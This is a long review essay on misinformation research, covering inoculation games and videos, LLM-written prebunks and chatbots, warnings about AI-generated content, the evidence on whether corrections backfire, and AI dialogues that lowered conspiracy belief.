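A prebunk can target a specific claim. For example, it might explain why voter rolls still list some people who have died, and why this doesn't mean that anyone votes in their name. This gives people the facts they need, but only if the writer correctly predicted which rumour they would meet. McGuire found some protection against arguments the prebunk had not mentioned, though.

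Other prebunks teach people to recognise a manipulation technique, such as fearmongering or the false dilemma, in any claim. They apply to rumours that nobody predicted, but provide no facts about them. They also rely on the assumption that manipulative content tends to be false or misleading, but a true story can be manipulative too.

People can be given the refutation in step 3 or produce it themselves, with much the same trade-off as for consider-the-opposite prompts. A chatbot could in principle combine the two by having people argue against the claim and helping when they get stuck.

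### Games and videos without AI

In the game *Bad News*, players build a following by spreading fake news and learn six manipulation techniques as they do so. *Good News about Bad News* (2020) reports a randomised trial in which players rated false headlines as less reliable than a control group did (d = 0.60). The headlines were invented and differed from those in the game, so players could not have memorised them.

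Real misinformation is a harder test of inoculation. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (2022) reports a survey in which 968 people rated two sets of news items, one before and one after playing an inoculation game. People who had already played gave lower ratings to the false items in one set (d = 0.20), but there was no detectable effect for the other set (d = 0.03).

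Videos reach more people than games because a campaign can buy advertising slots for them. In a 2022 field study on YouTube, short videos improved viewers' recognition of a manipulation technique by about 5 to 10% when a quiz question followed within a day. Instagram users scroll faster and pay less attention. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) tested a video there in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, showing 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34 a 19-second advertisement about emotional manipulation. The advertisement's weakened dose of manipulation was an invented headline, "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer".

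Between one and ten days later, people saw a poll in the same feed and chose whether an invented headline used fearmongering (the correct answer) or a false dilemma. Of the 403 people who answered in the video group, 59.6% got it right, compared with 38.2% of the 403 in the control group. This gap of 21 percentage points was a similar size five months later.

The difference is large for such a short video, but the poll was an easy test. Anyone who remembered that the advertisement was about fear could pick "fearmongering" without analysing the headline. The control group scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of the gap reflects a wrong answer that many people found attractive. The poll also had no harmless headline, so it can't show whether viewers had started to see fearmongering where there was none.

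The two groups also differed in more than whether they saw the video. Van der Linden and colleagues assigned people by birth month, which is close to random, but in the video group they polled only people who had watched at least half of the advertisement. These people were 12% of those it reached and were presumably more interested than average. The researchers did not filter the control group this way. Fewer than 1% of the people in either group answered the poll. If the other 88% of the audience learned nothing, the average improvement across everyone who saw the advertisement would be at most about 2.6 points, which could still be worthwhile at $8.25 per thousand showings. Google paid for the study, and its Jigsaw unit helped plan the campaign.

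### Better judgment or more doubt

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, argue that earlier research on the games had not separated discernment from general doubt. They reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and of *Go Viral!*, a similar game about COVID-19, and measured discernment by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve.

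One of the five studies used 18 false headlines and only three true ones, and left the true ones out of its main analysis. When Modirrousta-Galian and Higham included them, players were no better at separating true from false in any of the four tests after the game, but were more inclined to call any headline false. In a survey of 1,771 *Go Viral!* players, the ability to tell true from false barely improved (the area under the curve rose from 0.89 to 0.90, d = 0.06), while the shift towards answering "false" was several times larger (d = 0.27).

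Modirrousta-Galian and Higham think a game that slightly reduces belief in both true and false claims could leave the public worse off. Someone who doubts sound evidence about vaccines may not get vaccinated, which could do more harm than wrongly believing that 5G masts cause COVID-19. The overall effect depends on which true and false claims people meet, which a headline test doesn't measure.

Four research teams then repeated an earlier *Bad News* experiment with more true items. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (2023), they report that playing the game reduced belief in false tweets every time, and in true tweets by the same amount or almost the same. They add that the choice of test items can create or hide an apparent benefit. Suppose a game makes people one point more sceptical of everything, on a scale whose lowest score is 1. If the false items start at 5 and the true ones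 at 1.5, belief in the false items can fall by the full point but belief in the true ones by only half a point. Players will then seem to have become better at telling true from false, although they would seem to have become worse if the starting points were reversed.

The inoculation researchers replied with a much larger analysis using the same kind of method. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination. Van der Linden, a co-author, and colleagues cite it as evidence that inoculation does this without making people unduly sceptical of credible content. Some of the team helped to develop the interventions, but their analysis covers far more evidence than five studies of two games.

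Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what people are asked to tell apart. Simchon and colleagues describe the goal as distinguishing credible from manipulative content, whereas Modirrousta-Galian and Higham ask about true and false news. A calm, well-written lie would be false without counting as manipulative. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that content can be emotionally charged without being fallacious, and they cite a 2024 study by Pennycook and co-authors in which inoculation improved people's judgment of accuracy only when combined with a reminder to think about accuracy.

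Later tests of *Bad News* itself have been disappointing. An earlier study in India found better discrimination after play, but everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. *Re-examining the bad news game* (2025), a preregistered repeat, swapped the order of the sets for half of the participants. It found no significant change in discrimination and, across both orders, no significant increase in doubt.

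Adding feedback may fix the games. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (2024), Leder, Schellinger and colleagues found that people became better at telling misinformation from other content when the games included exercises with feedback on their answers. The debiasing game that improved later decisions in Sellier and colleagues' experiment also included practice with feedback.

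Another possible side effect, besides general doubt, is that people learn to check only one side's claims. In exploratory analyses, *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* (2023) reports that an inoculation about accuracy made people slightly better at spotting false statements against climate action (0.11 standard deviations). Their judgments of true statements hardly changed, so they had not become more doubtful in general. But they were no better at spotting false statements *in favour of* climate action, which suggests that they had learned to check only the claims against it.

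There is fairly good evidence that a short lesson helps people recognise the technique it describes, but only weak evidence that *Bad News* in its original form helps people tell true news from false.

### Prebunks that an LLM writes

Claim-specific prebunks depend on someone writing them quickly. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues tested whether an LLM could do this in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024). In August 2024, they gave half of 4,293 registered US voters a prebunk written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the other half an LLM-written article about remote work. All of the voters then received a lightly edited article from the right-wing news site Breitbart that promoted one of five rumours about elections, such as widespread voter fraud or hacked voting machines.

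The researchers developed the LLM's instructions using only the voter fraud rumour. They generated a prebunk, had experienced reviewers read it, and revised the instructions, repeating the process until the prebunk needed no more edits. They then used the final instructions to generate prebunks for the other four rumours without further review. Each time, the LLM also received the Breitbart article and official facts about election security.

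Average belief in the assigned rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 on a 0–10 scale among voters who had read about remote work (the control group), but went from 4.85 to 4.78 among those who had read a prebunk. The prebunk's effect of about half a point (d = 0.23) therefore came mostly from preventing a rise, as McGuire's model predicts. The most persuasive Breitbart article, about names that should not be on voter rolls, raised belief by a full point in the control group but by only 0.05 points after a prebunk. An article about late-counted votes for Joe Biden did not raise average belief, and the prebunk against it had no detectable effect.

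Voters who read a prebunk also became more confident in accurate facts about elections, which would not happen if the prebunk had only made them more doubtful in general. Their confidence in the national count fell 0.19 points less than the control group's.

Linegar and colleagues conclude that purely AI-generated prebunks were as effective as human-reviewed ones, but their design gives this claim little support. They compared the voter fraud prebunk with those for the other four rumours, rather than comparing a reviewed and an unreviewed prebunk about the same rumour, so any effect of human review is mixed up with differences in the rumours and the Breitbart articles. They had not preregistered the comparison, and with only a fifth of the sample on each rumour, they could easily have missed a real difference.

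The experiment also did not include any human-written prebunks. A later paper by the same team describes the result as showing no evidence that AI-written articles were less effective than human-written ones, but the experiment did not compare the two. It did show that LLM-written prebunks worked better than an irrelevant article.

Real prebunking would also be harder, because in the experiment the LLM had seen the exact article it needed to counter, and voters read that article straight after the prebunk. Most of them had probably heard the rumours already, since average belief before the experiment was close to the middle of the scale, and above 7 among Republicans. For those who had, the prebunk partly corrected an existing belief and partly protected them against a new article. Some inoculation researchers call treatment at this stage "therapeutic".

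### A chatbot against an article

In a second experiment, reported in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, the same team (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversation helps, using data separate from the August study's and a different LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They recruited 5,432 registered voters for a first survey between 24 October and 4 November 2024, just before the presidential election. They randomly assigned each voter to chat with a chatbot or read two short articles, and to receive either prebunks or neutral material in that format. Everyone then read two real articles promoting rumours about either voter rolls or voting by non-citizens.

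The researchers kept the information in the two formats as similar as possible. The chatbot followed a script using three LLM components. One interpreted each message from the voter, another tracked the script and chose the next step, and the third wrote the reply. The chatbot introduced a rumour, gave the arguments from the prebunk article, asked for a reaction and answered questions before moving on. This script is more rigid than the AI dialogues of Costello and colleagues, which start from each person's own reasons.

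Across both formats, prebunking lowered belief in the assigned rumours by 0.32 points out of 10 compared with the neutral material. Belief in the rumours that the prebunk had not covered also fell, by about half a point. Linegar and colleagues interpret this as broader resistance to misinformation, but it could also mean that voters had become less willing to believe any report of election problems. The experiment did not measure belief in a true report, such as a documented counting error, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

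Linegar and colleagues had predicted in their preregistration that the chatbot would work better than the articles. On rumour belief, it didn't.

| | Articles | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Number of voters | 624 | 4,808 |
| Effect on belief in the assigned rumours (0–10) | −0.66 | −0.29 |
| Effect on confidence in the national count (0–10) | +0.02 | +0.20 |

These estimates compare prebunks with neutral material within each format. The articles reduced rumour belief by 0.37 points more than the chatbot did (95% confidence interval from almost exactly zero to 0.74), a difference just short of statistical significance. Even though only about one voter in nine was in the article group, the interval suggests that any chatbot advantage on this measure is probably very small. The chatbot had the larger estimated effect on confidence in the count, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

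One reason may be that a conversation requires people to take part. Of the voters assigned to the chatbot, 31% sent fewer than three messages, and the share was slightly higher for the prebunking chatbot than for the neutral one. If people who barely replied got nothing from it, the chatbot's effect on the rest would be around −0.43. This is still a smaller effect than the estimate for the articles, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Articles are also more practical because people get all of the content just by reading, and they cost less to deliver.

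### Building a refutation with a chatbot

Szabó and colleagues built a chatbot that makes people produce refutations themselves, whereas Linegar and colleagues' chatbot mostly presented them. They call this method conversational inoculation and presented it at CHI 2026, a major conference on human-computer interaction. Their chatbot, Forty, runs on GPT-4o. At first, it argued for a misconception, such as that daily brushing damages enamel, and pressed the participant to disprove it. When one participant asked for sources, Forty declined and replied that searching for them would strengthen the participant's ability to resist misinformation.

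The experiment had 65 participants, of whom 61 remained after an attention check. Each of them went through four lessons, on exercise and mental health, binge drinking, dental hygiene and protecting nature, with a different treatment in each lesson:

- Chatbot: they argued with Forty.
- Reading: they read an essay in support of the true belief.
- Writing: they refuted four misconceptions in a short essay, using outside sources but no AI.
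- Control: they had no treatment.

They then read a persuasive five-paragraph attack on the true belief, with misused citations. The table shows the average fall in certainty on a 15-point scale and a statistical model's estimate of how much each treatment reduced that fall.

| Treatment | Fall from just before the attack | Fall over the whole lesson | Model's estimated protection |
|---|---|---|---|
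| Control | 2.18 | 2.23 | – |
| Reading | 1.80 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Writing | 1.62 | 1.64 | 0.04 |
| Chatbot | 0.50 | 1.35 | 0.32 |

The chatbot looks far better than anything else in the first column, and its advantage over no treatment is statistically significant in a direct comparison (p = .001). Its advantages over reading (p = .07) and writing (p = .08) are not significant, and neither is the overall test for any difference among the four conditions (p = .09). When Szabó and colleagues adjusted for how far each person's certainty had fallen in the control lesson, the chatbot beat both reading and writing in pairwise tests, but the overall test was again not significant (p = .64).

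The results in the other two columns are less favourable. Over the whole lesson, certainty fell least with the reading essay. The statistical model accounts for differences between people and topics, because the attack on exercise was much more damaging than the one on dental hygiene. In that model, no treatment had a significant protective effect, and the estimate for reading is slightly higher than the one for the chatbot.

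The chatbot's two averages are hard to reconcile, since certainty rose slightly during the conversation. The likely explanation is that Szabó and colleagues removed outliers before calculating the averages. If most people in a group hardly change their minds, a rule based on the typical spread will count a large fall in certainty as an outlier and remove exactly the people the treatment failed to protect. The published averages don't show whether this happened, but they make the 0.50 figure an unreliable basis for ranking the treatments.

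Even a clear result would not have isolated the effect of conversation. The reading essay contained no misconceptions or refutations, so it was McGuire's supporting text, not a written prebunk. A fair comparison would have used an essay that refuted the same four misconceptions as the chatbot. The attack also came immediately after the treatment, although the effect of inoculation usually shows more clearly after a delay. Some participants found the chatbot unconvincing. One complained that it "seemed to change its position", which it had to do because it began on the wrong side. The method looks workable, but with 61 people and such mixed results, the experiment provides no good evidence that it beats reading.

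### Warning people about AI itself

LLMs can also write the misinformation, so another approach is to warn people about the source. Spearing, Gile and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 1,223 Americans in total (*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, 2025). Participants read a misleading article that ChatGPT had mostly written. It argued for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich end up benefiting everyone. Whether the named author was ChatGPT or an unknown human made no significant difference to how much the article influenced participants.

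In the first experiment, some participants read a warning before the article. The 174-word text said that AI systems pick up human biases and sometimes produce false statements. It lowered their trust in AI-generated information in general, but they agreed with the article's conclusions as much as people who had not read the warning. ChatGPT's own disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", affected neither trust nor agreement.

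In their second experiment, Spearing and colleagues used a more specific warning, which said that AI tools can invent statistics, quotations and experts. The new article included such inventions, among them a fictitious professor and made-up research on tax incentives. They compared the warning with a 77-word debunking shown after the article, which said that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading and summarised criticisms of the theory.

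| | Lowered trust in AI | Lowered the article's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before | Yes | Not significantly (d = 0.25) |
| Debunking after | Not significantly | Yes (d = 0.36) |
| Both | Yes | Yes, more than either alone |

The difference between the effects of debunking and warning on the article's influence was far from significant (p = .41), and the warning's own effect was close to significant (p = .07), so these results don't show that debunking works and warnings don't. Among people who received both interventions, agreement was no longer clearly higher than among people who had never read the misleading article. Spearing and colleagues say the combination eliminated the article's influence, but a modest remaining effect would also fit their data.

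In McGuire's terms, the warning covered the first step but not the refutation. People who knew that AI can invent experts still couldn't tell during an online survey whether this professor existed or what was wrong with the economic argument. Spearing and colleagues similarly suggest that participants knew too little about trickle-down economics to find the flaws themselves. The debunking gave them at least some of the information they lacked.

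A general warning about AI could also make people reject accurate information. Spearing and colleagues could not measure this, because no group in either experiment read the warning and then an accurate article by an AI. If the warning does have this effect, it would undermine LLM-written prebunks like those of Linegar and colleagues.

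## Whether corrections backfire

The short debunking text in Spearing and colleagues' experiment reduced the influence of a misleading article. Readers of much of the news coverage of the 2010s would have expected the correction to backfire, at least on politics, and strengthen belief in the false claim. If backfiring were common, an AI assistant that corrects thousands of users a day could do a lot of harm.

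### The experiments behind the claim

The worry that corrections backfire mostly goes back to *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010). In autumn 2005, 130 undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news article about a speech in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war by citing the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. For some students, chosen at random, the article also described the Duelfer Report, which documented that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction (WMD) and no active production programme just before the US invasion.

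The students then said how far they agreed with a statement that Iraq had an active weapons programme and large stockpiles just before the invasion, but that Saddam had been able to hide or destroy the weapons before US forces arrived. Among the 33 conservatives, 32% agreed without the correction and 64% with it. Among the other 97 students, 22% agreed without the correction and 13% with it.

Nyhan and Reifler attribute the backfire to people arguing against unwelcome information in their heads, which may leave them with more arguments for their own view than they started with. Distrust of the media would not be enough to explain it, because people who distrust a correction can just ignore it. But the study had so few conservatives that the gap between 32% and 64% comes down to about five students. The statement was also an odd test, because it includes a reason why nobody found any weapons.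 Students who had just read that there were none may have found that reason more appealing than students who had not.

In spring 2006, Nyhan and Reifler ran more experiments with 197 students, including one with a simpler article and question about WMD.

| Claim | Group expected to resist | Result of the correction in that group |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had WMD (2005, long statement) | Conservatives | Agreement higher (64% against 32%) |
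| Iraq had WMD (2006, simpler statement) | Conservatives | Agreement lower |
| Bush's tax cuts increased government revenue | Conservatives | Agreement higher (67% against 36%) |
| Bush banned stem cell research | Liberals | No significant change |

Another experiment, on a claim about a gas pipeline in Afghanistan, had no significant results of interest, so backfire appeared in two of the five experiments. Whether the articles came from the *New York Times* or Fox News made no detectable difference.

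Nyhan and Reifler suggest several reasons why the WMD result reversed within months. The Bush administration had moved away from WMD as its case for war, conservatives had come to care less about Iraq, and the simpler question left less room for counterarguments. They also looked separately at students who called Iraq the country's most important problem, and found that the correction didn't work on the eight conservatives among them. They admit that this analysis "pushes the data to the limit".

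Nyhan and Reifler (2010) originally concluded that corrections can fail and can sometimes strengthen a false belief among the people most likely to hold it. *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2021) describes how others turned this into a general rule that corrections are counterproductive.

### Larger tests

The political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter expected to find backfire on many issues, and wanted to know which would provoke liberals and which conservatives. In an interview with the journalism institute Poynter (2016), they describe testing controversial statements by well-known politicians at the height of that year's presidential primaries. The first version of their study covered 8,100 people and 36 topics. They found backfire on only one topic, WMD in Iraq, and it disappeared when they replaced a convoluted question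 with a simpler one. Their published study, with 52 issues and more than 10,100 people, reports no backfire from any correction.

People in these experiments accepted a correction most readily when it contradicted a politician from the other side. But people across the political spectrum generally moved at least part of the way towards the facts, even when the correction was unwelcome. Their policy preferences did not change, so someone could accept that a politician was wrong about crime and still want the same laws.

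Nyhan and Reifler then worked with Wood and Porter on a study in which correcting a statement by Donald Trump about crime reduced misperceptions among supporters of both candidates. *Processing political misinformation* (2017) also found no backfire in either of its two experiments on claims by Trump. An excerpt from *The Debunking Handbook 2020* posted by Cook and BaerbelW (2020) tells communicators not to hold back corrections for fear of backfire, which it says happens "only occasionally". Nyhan now calls such effects "extremely rare in practice".

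Something else must then explain why so many false beliefs last. In a 2015 poll that Nyhan cites, 42% of Americans still believed that US troops had found WMD in Iraq. Nyhan points out that politicians and friendly media keep repeating such claims, that the effects of corrections often fade, and that corrections seldom reach the people who need them. Before the 2016 US election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. An AI assistant could help with this last problem because it can respond when a user brings up the claim.

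### Worldview, familiarity and continued influence

Nyhan and Reifler reported a worldview backfire effect, in which a correction threatens someone's political or moral outlook and they defend the belief. The effect should therefore be strongest for beliefs that people hold firmly or consider important. Swire-Thompson and colleagues point out that researchers have found it only in subgroups, and not consistently in the same ones. An analyst who checks 20 subgroups at the usual 5% threshold can expect about one significant result by chance.

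A familiarity backfire effect could occur even if no one felt threatened by the correction. A correction such as "the vaccine does not alter your DNA" repeats the link between vaccines and altered DNA. If people later remember the link but forget the "not", the correction could increase their belief in the myth. For this reason, fact-checking guides used to recommend repeating a myth as little as possible.

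*Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) says the only clear demonstration of this effect was in an unpublished manuscript. In that study, people who had read a flyer of myths and facts about the flu vaccine misremembered many of the myths as facts half an hour later, and liked the vaccine less than people who hadn't seen the flyer. Another team later tested the same flyer and found that it reduced misconceptions, and by more than a version without the myths did.

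Ecker and colleagues then tested the case where familiarity should do the most harm, a correction that introduces people to a false claim they have never heard. They presented obscure claims as social media posts. Some participants saw the false claims only in a fact-check, marked with a red cross and the word "FALSE" but without an explanation that might help them remember the correction. A week later, participants answered questions that tested whether they relied on the claims in their reasoning. The first of three experiments showed a small backfire effect. Across all three, with 1,718 people in total, those who had seen only the corrections did not hold stronger misconceptions than those who had seen nothing.

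Both kinds of backfire are easy to confuse with continued influence, a much better established effect in which people still use a false claim in their reasoning after a clear and credible correction. For example, someone may accept that a warehouse fire had nothing to do with stored paint and still mention the paint when asked why there was so much smoke. The correction has partly worked, because they rely on the claim less than they did before. One theory is that a question brings the familiar claim to mind automatically, while recalling the correction takes effort and sometimes fails.

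*Debunking*, a 2017 meta-analysis of 52 samples with 6,878 people, found that corrections had a large effect on belief (d between 1.14 and 1.33), but the misinformation's remaining influence was also large (0.75 to 1.06). Corrections worked less well when people had first come up with reasons to support the misinformation. Costello and colleagues begin their AI dialogues by asking people for such reasons, so the LLM may have a harder task than an ordinary fact-checker. The control group also writes down its reasons, which keeps the comparison fair.

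### How noise imitates backfire

Researchers often look for backfire by counting the people whose belief rose after a correction. But some people will give a higher rating the second time even without a correction, so this count can overstate backfire.

Suppose that people rate a claim from 0 to 10, that their settled opinions never change, and that random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points affects each rating. The difference between two ratings then has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²) = 2.83. Ignoring rounding and the ends of the scale, the chance that someone's second rating is at least 2 points higher is

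P(rise of 2 or more) = 1 − Φ(2 / 2.83) = 0.24

where Φ gives the share of a normal curve that lies below a given point. So 24 people in 100 appear to have become more convinced, although nobody tried to influence them.

If a correction lowers everyone's settled opinion by exactly 1 point, the noise has to push a rating up by 3 points to produce a rise of 2. The chance of that is 1 − Φ(3 / 2.83), or 0.14. A researcher without a control group could report that the correction backfired for 14% of people, when it worked on all of them. A control group would reveal the mistake, because 24% of people in it show the same rise without a correction.

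Real data look very similar. Swire-Thompson and colleagues gave people 21 false claims and counted how often belief ratings rose by at least 2 points on a 0–10 scale over three weeks. In the first experiment, ratings rose this much in 24% of cases without a correction and 13% with one. In the second, the figures were 25% and 14% (the paper's text swaps this second pair). None of the 21 claims had a significantly higher share of rises with a correction than without.

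In the second experiment, the share of corrected people whose belief rose ranged from 3% for one claim to 34% for another. Rises were more common for claims that the control group rated inconsistently. This inconsistency accounted for 37% of the differences between claims in the first experiment and 53% in the second. Unfamiliar claims also showed more rises in the second experiment, but unfamiliarity explained only about another 7% of the differences after accounting for inconsistency. Claims that people considered important were no more likely to show rises. Neither were claims they believed strongly, contrary to what the worldview explanation predicts.

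Swire-Thompson and colleagues also reviewed earlier research and found that 81% of reported backfire effects came from single-question measures, which tend to be noisier than measures that combine several questions. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated an experiment that had reported backfire, with several questions for each outcome, and did not reproduce the effect.

Chance differences between two very small groups could explain the 2005 result on WMD. Noise in repeated ratings can't, because Nyhan and Reifler compared separate groups of students who each gave only one rating. Swire-Thompson and colleagues did not seek out extreme believers, such as followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory, so their results provide little evidence about the most committed people.

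### The dispute over science misinformation

In 2023, a meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk misinformation about science were, on average, "not successful". After they corrected some errors in the data, the average effect was d = 0.11 (95% CI −0.04 to 0.26). The dispute since then has mostly been about what this number measures.

Chan and Albarracín use "correction effect" to mean the drop in belief that a correction causes. The "persistence effect" is the influence the misinformation still has after the correction, compared with never having heard it. They reversed the sign of the persistence effect and pooled it with the correction effect to get the "debunking effect".

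In the invented example from the first section, people who never heard a false claim rate it at 20, and people who heard it without a correction rate it at 50. The table gives three possible ratings after a correction.

| Belief after the correction | Correction effect | Persistence effect | Correction minus persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 10 | +10 |
| 35 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 40 | 10 | 20 | −10 |

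If a correction removes exactly half of the misinformation's influence, averaging the half removed with the half that remains gives an effect of zero. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to averaging the 5 pounds a dieter lost with the 5 more they wanted to lose, and wrongly concluding that the diet had no effect. When Simmons separated the two parts of the data, it was clear that corrections reduced belief (d = 0.48) and that misinformation kept some influence (d = 0.39). Simmons warns against quoting even these averages, because the underlying studies differ so much.

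Responding to the blog post, Chan and Albarracín objected that they had integrated the two effects with established multivariate methods, not averaged them. This makes little practical difference, since Simmons found that a simple average of all the effects also comes to 0.11. Chan and Albarracín also said that a nonsignificant debunking effect doesn't mean that corrections have no success, only that they "do not fare well against the misinformation".

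Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, made much the same criticism as Simmons in the journal that had published the meta-analysis. They estimated that 35% of the papers citing the meta-analysis took it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect. In a reply published the same day in October 2025, Chan and Albarracín put the number at 6 of 52 papers rather than 18.

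Chan and Albarracín give two main reasons for pooling in their reply. Only 28% of the experiments measured both effects, so combining the two effects used more data. The published results also seem biased in opposite directions, because studies that found weak correction appear to be missing, as do studies that found little persistence. They argue that the combined measure is more balanced.

The second reason does suggest that their estimate for the correction effect alone, d = 0.39, may be too high. But letting two biases offset each other doesn't improve the estimate of either effect. A negative debunking effect also doesn't necessarily signal backfire, contrary to what Chan and Albarracín write. In the bottom row of the table, the score is −10 even though the correction lowered belief from 50 to 40. Backfire would require a rating above 50.

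*Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)* (Hu, Lu and Yang, 2025) reproduced the original calculation but found that the result's significance depends on the statistical method. Either way, the original meta-analysis provides no evidence that corrections of science misinformation backfire. It suggests that corrections reduce belief in the misinformation but leave a good part of its influence in place.

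### Corrections from an AI

Conventional corrections seem to help a little even with conspiracy theories, where backfire might be expected because believers are often committed and distrust official sources. Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work best*, reports on a meta-analysis in which fact-checking and alternative explanations modestly reduced conspiracy beliefs.

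On average, AI dialogues also clearly change belief in the intended direction. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found a large fall in belief relative to the control conversation. They also tested a single LLM reply to the participant's reasons, which is the closest AI equivalent to a written correction. This single reply lowered belief by 10.3 points more than the control conversation did (95% credible interval 6.9 to 13.7).

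People who became angry and left could have distorted these averages. In that experiment, 26 people dropped out after starting the chat. When Costello and colleagues added them back, assuming their belief had not changed, the full dialogue still lowered belief by 12.5 points relative to the control. The dropouts might instead have become more convinced, but participants started at 80.7 on average, so a typical dropout could have risen by only about 19 points before reaching 100. Twenty-six such people among 929 could not turn a fall of this size into a rise.

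The same high starting point makes backfire in individuals hard to detect. Someone who starts at 100 cannot go higher, and someone who starts at 95 can rise only 5 points. Regression to the mean also pulls high ratings down. If few people's ratings rise in an AI dialogue experiment, that is therefore weaker evidence against backfire than it would be if they had started near the middle of the scale. Comparing the number of people whose ratings rose with the number in the control group corrects for regression to the mean, but not for the limit at the top of the scale.

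An average drop in belief can also hide a minority whose belief rises. On the same 0–10 scale, with the same noise, suppose an AI lowers the settled belief of 80 people by 2 points and raises that of 20 others by 2 points.

| True effect of the AI | People | Rises expected without the AI | Rises expected with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief falls by 2 | 80 | 19 | 6 |
| Belief increases by 2 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
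| Everyone | 100 | 24 | 16 |

Average belief falls by 1.2 points, and belief rises in fewer people than in the control group. The AI looks safe by both measures, even though it made one person in five more convinced. Finding fewer rises than in the control group therefore can't rule out backfire, although finding more would be evidence of it.

The average would show no effect if the AI moved half of the people up by 2 points and the other half down by 2. In that case, about 29 people in 100 would show a rise, compared with 24 in the control group, and an experiment would need roughly 1,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A wider spread of changes than in the control group would be another sign of opposite effects, but it could also mean that the AI persuaded some people and had no effect on others.

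To find such a minority, researchers need to predict who belongs to it before collecting the data, and then compare those people with similar people in the control group. The most conspiracy-minded are an obvious choice. Meyer and colleagues' questioning chatbot did not significantly reduce belief among them, but that does not show that their belief rose. A better test would identify them in advance, include theories they only half believe so that their ratings have room to rise, and randomly assign some of them to a control conversation.

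## The AI dialogues that reduced conspiracy belief

Attempts to talk people out of conspiracy theories had a poor record before 2024. Costello and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which 273 effects averaged only 0.16 on a scale similar to Cohen's d. A popular explanation was that these theories satisfy a psychological need, such as control or certainty, which gives believers a reason to ignore the facts. Costello and colleagues proposed instead that standard corrections fail because they don't answer each believer's own reasons. They tested this in two experiments between January and March 2024 using GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the most capable LLMs.

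### What the participants did

The participants were Americans from an online panel of paid survey-takers. In both experiments, the main steps were the same:

1. The participant described a conspiracy theory that they found credible. On the next page, they described the evidence or events that had led them to it.
2. GPT-4 Turbo restated the theory as one sentence. Its instructions were to give the basic assertion without the evidence, to pass no judgment, and to choose words the participant would agree with.
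3. The participant rated their belief in that sentence from 0 to 100.
4. The software randomly assigned the participant to an AI dialogue about the theory or to a control conversation.
5. The participant and the AI exchanged messages for three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average.
6. The participant rated the same sentence again.

Before the AI wrote anything, the software gave it the theory, the participant's first rating and their stated reasons, which appeared as a message from the participant. Its instructions were to "very effectively persuade" the person to stop believing the theory, using simple language. It could not search the web, and its replies were often hundreds of words long. Participants knew they were talking to an AI.

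The control group talked with the same AI about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. In the pet conversation, the AI had instructions to look for points to argue with, so these people also spent several minutes disagreeing with it. Ratings did not differ significantly between the three control topics. Comparison with this group corrects for regression to the mean and removes any effect of simply chatting with an AI.

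Participants in the first experiment began by rating 15 well-known conspiracy theories, such as that the US government knew about the attack on Pearl Harbor in advance. Seeing this list may have led some people to name a theory they would not otherwise have thought of, so Costello and colleagues dropped it from the second experiment. They also disabled pasting to stop participants from using an LLM to write their answers.

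Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, describes a conversation with a public version of the chatbot. Dollman proposed that COVID-19 had leaked from a laboratory, noting how close the Wuhan Institute of Virology is to the first outbreak. The AI praised Dollman's openness, agreed that it was natural to question the coincidence, and then argued against the theory at length. When the conversation turned to distrust of large organisations and bias among scientists, the AI again acknowledged the point before arguing back. Late in the exchange, Dollman asked for the single strongest piece of evidence against the theory and received the most convincing answer so far.

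Dollman thought the chatbot was too reactive, because it answered whatever the believer raised instead of leading with its best evidence. Its friendliness also seemed a little patronising, like a customer service agent's. The origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute, so the AI was also arguing against a claim that could be true.

### How far belief fell

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
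| Extra fall in belief compared with the control group (points) | 16.8 | 12.3 |
| 95% confidence interval | 13.8 to 19.7 | 10.1 to 14.7 |
| Reduction after the AI dialogue | 21.4% | 19.4% |
| Reduction after the control conversation | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Cohen's d | 1.15 | 0.79 |

The well-known 20% figure is the fall in belief in the treated groups, before subtracting the change in the control groups. With that change subtracted, the fall is about 20% in the first experiment and 16% in the second. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the people who argued with the AI ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Most participants therefore still thought their theory was more likely true than false, but they were less confident on average.

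The values of d are very large for this field, partly because Costello and colleagues divided by the spread of the first ratings, which was narrow. The effect in points is therefore a safer guide to its size. The effect lasted, with little change in belief over the two months after the dialogue.

### The correction

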